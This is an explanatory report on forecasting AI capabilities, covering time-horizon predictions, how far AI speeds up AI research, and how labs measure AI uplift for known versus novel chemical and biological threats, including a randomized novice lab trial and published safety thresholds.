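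Ajeya Cotra's predictions illustrate how hard it is to correct a forecast by the right amount. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours, though she warned that METR might be unable to measure horizons that long. November's figure was about a work week (40 hours), which is at the top of her first range and less than half of her second guess.

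*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November, though the forecast covers another year.

The most extreme overestimate came in August 2026, when the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99% of all current open questions in mathematics by the end of the year and prove at least a million conjectures. In a test that Adamczewski and Bloom began that month, the best model solved five of 68 Erdős conjectures.

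METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which quotes Naskręcki, helps explain why extrapolation goes wrong. It looks for changes in the rate of public discoveries after January 2026:

| Field | Example | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | AI helped solve three problems from five well-known lists | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
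| Faster algorithms | The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate | No clear acceleration |

The same models were available in all three fields. METR suggests that the differences may come from how much people spend on the search, how well the problems suit AI, and how much companies keep secret. Whatever the reason, a forecaster can't convert a trend in task length directly into a rate of discovery and has to estimate the conversion separately for each field.

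### How much should one discovery change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a single result should move someone. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that models only recall. If that's true, the forecaster gives AI a 2% chance of solving a particular major open problem within a year, and if it's false, 40%. Then a model solves the problem:

*new belief = (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.014 / 0.134 ≈ 10%*

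If the year had passed without a solution, the same calculation would have raised the belief from 70% to only 79%. Failure would have been weak evidence because it was more likely than success under both views.

The belief should drop to 10% only if the solution wasn't on record. Suppose there is also a 5% chance, on either view, that a published solution exists and the model finds it, as happened with Erdős Problem 333. Then the belief should fall only to about 27% until someone has checked for one.

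Now suppose the forecaster holds a weaker view, that models recombine known ideas and search through the results. Most of the ideas in the unit distance disproof came from published work, so a person with this view should have given such an event a fairly high chance, say 35%. The two forecasters compare as follows, where the overall forecast averages over the chance that the sceptical view is wrong:

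| Sceptical view | Belief before | Overall forecast before | Belief after | Overall forecast for a similar problem next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models only recall | 70% | 13% | 10% | 36% |
| Models recombine and search | 70% | 37% | 67% | 37% |

The second view remains almost unchanged, but only because it leads to practically the same forecast as its opposite. The first view was wrong, but it did lead people to expect something different.

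### Redefining novelty after the event

After a surprising result, people can change what they mean by a claim without noticing. Before May 2026, "models can't produce anything new" sounded like a claim about unsolved problems. Afterwards, a person could say that the disproof was only recombination and that the claim had always been about new concepts.

Sometimes the change is justified. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When a specialised machine beat the world champion in 1997, the sensible conclusion was that chess needed less general intelligence than he had thought. Solving open problems in mathematics may also turn out to need less than expected.

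We can tell a fair revision from an excuse by asking how much weight the forecaster gave the weaker view beforehand. Suppose the forecaster's 70% combined 40% for "only recall" and 30% for "recombine and search". After the event, these become 3% and 45%. The forecaster can still be a sceptic, but with 48% confidence instead of 70%. Thomas Wolf has nothing to revise on this point, because he wrote in advance that an elegant proof wouldn't count as a paradigm shift.

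Optimists also redefine their terms. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later defended the prediction by saying it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, a much narrower claim than most listeners had heard.

The weaker sceptical view becomes useful again if it rules something out. The most natural claim of this kind is that models recombine ideas well but rarely propose ones that break with a field's assumptions. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence from scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 took part. Only about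 one in 18 responded, and the models may already be out of date, but results from later models could refute this sort of claim.

### Saying in advance what would count

A forecast that uses the distinction between recall and reasoning should specify the field, what result would count, and how much help the model may have. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* comes close to this for software. It predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but more like hours or days at 90% reliability.

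OpenAI's September Lean check of its Navier–Stokes paper fits the first part. By one estimate, the check would have taken a person about 66 working years. But a single success doesn't establish a 50% success rate. METR also might not count the check as one long task, because it excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. Redwood's forecast is specific enough to test, but nobody has built the test yet.

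Adamczewski and Bloom's test already meets most of these requirements for mathematics, because they fixed the conjectures, the budget and the permitted help in advance. A forecaster can predict how many of the remaining 63 conjectures the next model will solve, and learn from the result.

Conceptual novelty is harder to define, but a forecaster can choose a countable sign of it. For example, the forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2028, at least 20 papers by people unconnected with an AI's developer will use a mathematical definition that the AI introduced. Suppose the "recombine and search" view gives this a 5% chance and the alternative gives it 30%. A forecaster who starts out 67% confident in "recombine and search" should drop to 25% if the papers appear and rise to 73% if they don't. Another solved conjecture would not separate the two views in this way.

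The forecast also has to specify what "an AI introduced" means. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann proof would be a hard case, because he guided the early stages. A definition that came out of such a collaboration would count as a success only if the forecast allowed expert guidance beyond a statement of the problem.

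## Could AI automate AI research without original ideas?

Even if a model never introduces a new mathematical definition, it could bring many forecast dates forward by speeding up the research that produces better models. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and they can often check a new method by training a model with it and measuring the result. That makes their field easier to automate than biology, where each test may take months.

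### Five steps of AI research

Most machine learning projects go through five steps, though researchers often repeat some of them. The examples below follow a real change that researchers made to most large language models a few years ago.

| Step | Example | Does it need conceptual novelty? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Why does training become unstable in large models? | Occasionally, when nobody has thought to ask |
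| Proposing a method | Rescale the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | Seldom, since most methods adapt earlier ones |
| Writing code | Change the training program | No |
| Running experiments | Train both versions and deal with crashes | No |
| Judging results | Decide whether the gain is real and will hold in a bigger model | Seldom, but it takes experience |

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, which uses an agent to do most of these steps. Much like FunSearch, it works by trial and selection. The agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. A person chooses the question and the score beforehand.

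Yu and colleagues tried their discovery system on AutoResearch, using a statistical model to decide which candidates to test. From the same starting point, the system improved the score about 2.4 times as much as a language model that relied on its own reflection. The gain came from choosing experiments better, not from a new concept. But an improvement to a small model may not carry over to a large one.

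### Where have the gains come from?

People who expect AI to speed up AI research without original ideas argue that most progress comes from adapting known methods, testing them and keeping what works, and that models can already do much of this. Critics usually reply that most progress comes from a few conceptual advances and good judgment about what to try, so speeding up everything else would achieve little.

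Both sides can agree that better methods matter a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability to the amount of computation used in training:

*capability = k × log(training computation) + b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If computation had not grown, the capability of leading models would have risen by about 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55.

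The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. The estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5, and the third implies 20.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes even more of the progress to methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He can see internal data that Ho and colleagues could not, but neither estimate separates new concepts from careful tuning.

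Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace efficiency gains to individual changes. They removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the required computation by less than a factor of 2, yet an earlier statistical study had estimated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

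Much of the gap closes if some improvements are worth more in larger models. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In these experiments it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extrapolating to the computation that developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360:

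| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | About 2.6 times | 12% |

The scale is logarithmic because successive gains multiply. Two changes in eleven years account for 88% of the total, which seems to support those who credit rare advances. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so most of the 352 is extrapolation. A factor of about 6.5 also remains unexplained.

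It's also doubtful that either change needed a new concept. The better balance between model size and data came from measurement. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. The Transformer is harder to classify. Its central mechanism, attention, was published in 2014, and LSTM-based translation programs already used it. The Transformer's inventors kept attention, added other known parts and removed the step-by-step processing that most researchers had thought necessary. That is mostly recombination, but recognizing that step-by-step processing could be removed took unusual judgment.

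The same pattern appears in a more recent advance, models trained to reason before answering. Reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning were both well known before anyone combined them at this scale. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, probably because of these models. Their method also detected false accelerations in 38% of simulations, but METR's task lengths show a similar change in 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. They scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

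### AI's research ideas, before and after the experiment

Recombination helps only if somebody picks the right things to combine. Chenglei Si and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models can do this in AI research. In the first stage, a model with access to the literature wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, and a program removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the model, rated its ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas.

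The second stage, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. Forty-three researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, from either the model or an expert, and spent over 100 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
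|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas were less effective than they had first looked. Their effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. However, the remaining gap of 0.65 was not statistically significant, so the AI ideas may have been about as effective as the experts'. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model.

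For automation, the final level matters more than the size of the fall. The bad ideas matter less if an agent can test each one overnight than if a researcher needs 100 hours.

### Tests of the other steps

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests the coding and the experiments. An agent receives one of 20 recent machine-learning papers and has to reproduce its results without seeing the original code. Graders check 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%.

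Those scores are far out of date, since models now often complete tasks that take a person days. PaperBench also supplies the question, the method and the expected results, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can do the parts of research that need no originality.

In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, tried the opposite approach in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* and supplied no ideas. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and some computing tools, and told them to make real progress and not stop. A few weeks later the agents had written notes, draft papers and machine-checkable proofs on five subjects in optimization theory and the physical sciences.

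Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. But they estimate a full review would take them months, and they don't yet know how much of the work is new. The fields were also outside AI, though optimization theory is fairly close to it. Still, the agents chose their own questions within each field, and much of what they produced looks like the incremental work that fills most scientific journals.

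Judging results may be the hardest step to hand over to AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Models can also review papers, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which their reviews focused on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than experts' reviews did.

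### What the companies say

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That figure overstates the gain in research, because models write longer code than people do, and people produce more code they hardly need when writing it is easy. The company wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgment.

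Anthropic's surveys of its staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its survey revealed little about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the wording. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later Anthropic survey suggested that staff had become four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked the company for basic details, including the survey question and how long people had spent answering it.

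A better estimate came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

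The figure matters partly because Anthropic has set a formal threshold close to it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will treat progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

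In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of text after pre-training. Since February 2026, the error has been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. The text comes from OpenAI's own code, so progress on other subjects may have been slower, and the trend alone doesn't show whether AI, computing power or human ideas caused the speedup.

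### The bottleneck formula

Even very fast automation of some steps may do little for the whole. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

*overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)*

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 days of the work tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days. That is about 3.6 times faster overall, and the work AI didn't speed up now takes 71% of the time. In a small real example that Google DeepMind reported in 2025, AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

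| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Automating a larger share of the work usually raises the overall speedup more than making the automated part faster. If 80% of the work is done ten times faster, the overall speedup is 3.6. Making that 80% infinitely fast raises the speedup only to 5, while extending the tenfold automation to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9. A forecaster should therefore pay close attention to which steps people still have to do themselves.

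An overall speedup doesn't identify those steps. A project would finish twice as fast if AI made 56% of the work ten times faster, or 80% of it 2.7 times faster. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic fits either of these combinations and many others.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice they can use cheap coding to make up for scarce insight, for example by testing twenty mediocre ideas instead of thinking for a month about one. Economists often model this kind of substitution by multiplying the inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses such a model, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

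*rate of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45*

With computing power fixed, this formula implies that researchers who are ten times as productive make progress 3.5 times as fast, almost the same as in the 100-day example. If they are a hundred times as productive, progress is 12.6 times as fast under this formula but 4.8 times as fast under the bottleneck formula. The two models give similar results for modest automation but very different ones for extreme automation, so the speedups measured so far can't show which is right.

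### Is the remainder ideas, judgment or computing power?

There is a fairly good case that computing power is now the main constraint on AI research. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment may occupy thousands of chips for days. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, but he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers needed computing power to discover most of those algorithms.

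Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. In the formula above, doubling progress requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive if computing power is fixed, but only twice as productive if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that this brings AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but that does not cover the computing power used for experiments.

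Cotra's figure for researchers' productivity is much higher. Methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Assuming that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries would run out sooner. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra's estimate implies that labor can hardly be the main constraint, since a tenfold gain in it only doubles progress, but this isn't independent evidence because the estimate already assumes that computing power matters as much as labor. The twelvefold figure has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

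Judgment and computing power can partly replace each other. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who tests it only at the smaller size would probably drop it. A researcher with good judgment might guess that it will help more in larger runs, but without that judgment, finding out would take 100,000 times as much computation. Davidson thinks effects like this will slow AI-driven progress only slightly, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, at sizes close to the ones they use.

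Models may also acquire research judgment. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that they seem unable to form new hunches from what they encounter while working, which is much of what people mean by a researcher's taste. But agents can keep notes, and a company can train its next model on the records of thousands of its own experiments, including unpublished failures.

The largest known gains came mostly from known parts and careful measurement, which weakens the case that ideas are the main constraint. Ideas could still become the main constraint if researchers start running out of good ways to recombine known parts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt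 had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

Researchers could test this without waiting for 2027 by training a model on text from before 2017, giving it the computers of that time, and asking it to improve on the LSTM. This would be much easier to run than the Einstein test, because the web already contained plenty of text by 2016 and the original Transformer took only three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. If the model tried a design without step-by-step processing and recognized from the measurements that it was better, a shortage of original ideas would seem a poor reason to expect AI research to slow down.

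## How do risk assessments separate help with known threats from help with new ones?

People who assess AI risks treat help with known threats separately from help in creating new ones because help with a known threat, like much of AI research, needs no original ideas. Most of these assessments concern chemical and biological weapons.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other resources available to them. In its simplest form:

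*uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it*

The second term is the baseline, and the answer depends heavily on which baseline an assessor picks. Here are some invented figures for a novice attempting a difficult technical project:

| Resources | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Books, but no internet | 1% |
| A search engine | 4% |
| A search engine and last year's model | 6% |
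| A search engine and this year's model | 8% |

This year's model raises the chance of success by 7 percentage points compared with having no internet, making success eight times as likely. It adds 4 points compared with a search engine, which doubles the chance, and 2 points compared with last year's model, an increase of a third. All three comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company that wants to know what one more release would change can compare it with last year's model, if people can still get that model. A government that wants to know how far AI has changed the danger should compare this year's model with the search engine.

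Comparing each model only with the one before can be misleading over several years. If every new model raises the chance of success by a third, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the chance is more than four times what it was.

A model can also change how many people try. If 50 people attempt the project with a search engine, about 2 succeed. If the new model leads 100 people to attempt it, about 8 succeed. The number of successes quadruples, although each person's chance only doubles.

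### Is repeating public knowledge any help?

The argument that a model limited to recall adds little runs like this:

1. Everything the model says about a known threat is already public.
2. A determined person could find it without the model.
3. So the model gives that person almost nothing.

This argument is fairly convincing when the person is a specialist who has already read the literature. For everyone else, the second premise wrongly assumes that people can find whatever is public. Even a specialist's list of open Erdős problems included several for which GPT-5 found published solutions, and a beginner will miss far more published work.

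Finding a text is also only part of the work, even when every fact needed is already published. The papers Swanson used to link fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome were all in the library, but nobody had put them together before he did. Scientific articles leave out what their authors expect readers to know, and a model can fill in those gaps and answer follow-up questions. It can also suggest what went wrong in a failed attempt from a description or photograph, which no book can do.

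A sceptic can answer that models also mislead people, and that a beginner may spend weeks acting on a wrong answer that an expert might spot at once. A difficult project also takes money, equipment and practical skill, not all of which a model can supply by answering questions. These are good objections, but only an experiment can settle how much they matter.

### Why a good test score may not become practical ability

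Companies often start with written tests, which are cheap and quick. By 2025 leading models were outscoring experts on several tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But such tests don't measure uplift, which depends on what a person can do with a model's answers. Experts usually write the questions in technical language, so the model gets a clearly defined problem that a beginner might not know how to formulate.

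Some practical skills are also hard to write down. People learn this tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, by doing, and they seldom or never record it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

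If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model trained on text should help beginners much less than one would expect from its test scores, because the missing knowledge was never in the text. But people record some of that knowledge in other forms, especially video.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, gave them all four hours of training in how to use AI models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

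The participants then worked alone on five biology tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in. The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | P-value |
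|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.759 |
| Completed the core task with the most successes | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| The same task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

AI made no significant difference on the main question, and the group without it did very slightly better. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant among all 153 participants.

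With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

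They therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

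Before the trial, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They badly underestimated the difficulty, since less than 12% of each group completed it. But they expected the AI group's completion rate to be 2.25 times the internet group's, which is within the trial's range, so the result doesn't refute their view of how much AI would help.

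### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

Tacit knowledge explains only some of the results. The researchers had expected one core task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI completed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Both could watch videos, which probably conveyed some of the skill that written instructions leave out.

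On another core task, the trouble came at least partly from the models, which often gave wrong technical details. These errors were failures of knowledge or reasoning, not of manual skill, and many participants couldn't recognise them. The AI group submitted its first requests for supplies sooner than the other group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. People who used the models more were no more likely to complete the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to believe less that the models were helping, while the other group increasingly believed that models would have helped.

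This second obstacle has probably shrunk, because models are now much better at technical work. We can't tell by how much from METR's time horizons, which are based on computer tasks rather than laboratory work. Still, a forecaster should expect the largest gains where 2025 models gave wrong answers, and smaller gains where people mainly needed practice.

The trial provides a measured baseline for novices in mid-2025, and it's a good reason to doubt anyone who converts a written test score directly into a level of danger. It can't show that today's models are safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Every participant had a working laboratory, so the trial also doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain one. A repeat with current models and many more participants would be far more informative, though its results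 would also be months old by the time they appeared.

### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks that set out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, separates "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from "novel" ones (CB-2). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it could introduce unprecedented new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the more specific definition of High for biology and chemistry.

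| Level | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
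| Anthropic, novel (CB-2) | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Complete work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Not stated |

The fixed dates keep small yearly increases from being overlooked. If OpenAI compares every model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, modest gains will eventually add up to a large one. But a 2021 baseline gets harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block AI answers in search results to create a group without AI, and they couldn't make participants forget what they had already learned from chatbots.

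Both companies allow a more lenient comparison. Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. OpenAI has likewise said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument is reasonable for one company, but if every company uses its rivals as the baseline, the total risk can rise a lot while each company's contribution looks small.

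The levels also combine the user's skill with the novelty of the threat, so an expert working on a known threat fits neither level neatly. Such users exist. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions information that might save even experts time and lists it as evidence about known weapons.

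OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic promises to filter requests and answers, check the users it exempts from those filters, and protect the model from theft. For novel weapons, it promises to apply protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

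### What counts as evidence of help with new threats?

Assessors can study help with known threats by giving novices harmless tasks that need similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did. Help with new threats is harder to test because world-leading specialists are scarce and nobody can responsibly run a trial that ends in a new weapon. Companies instead give expert teams stand-in projects and ask other experts to grade the plans.

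Neither framework sets a pass mark. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case that this model had not reached the novel level depended on exercises with people. In these exercises, the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of was from May.

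Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) concludes that the model should count as CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had been less sure about the earlier Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5* calls the decision about that model "much less clear" than previous ones and adds that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

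The wording of the threshold affects a case like that. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the novel-weapons level "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the earlier version focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic considers this a clarification, but the new wording is harder to meet on this point, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Comparisons of classifications from before and after May need to account for which version applied.

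### Mythos 5.2 and the chance of a sudden change

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it hadn't reached the novel level either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of the exercise with expert teams. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

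This is a large uplift in speed, since fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed. But there may have been little uplift if the measure is whether the plans would work, because producing an unworkable plan faster doesn't get anyone closer to a result. The participants' statements are also weak evidence, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Mythos 5.2 was very capable at literature review and computational analysis, but Anthropic reported that it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Its ability to find and process recorded knowledge was therefore well ahead of its judgment about what was new or important.

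Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold, because it was only a modest improvement on earlier models. But he expects somebody to find a way around the weaknesses eventually, and he isn't convinced that tests of this kind will catch the change in advance. He also wants Anthropic to specify what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

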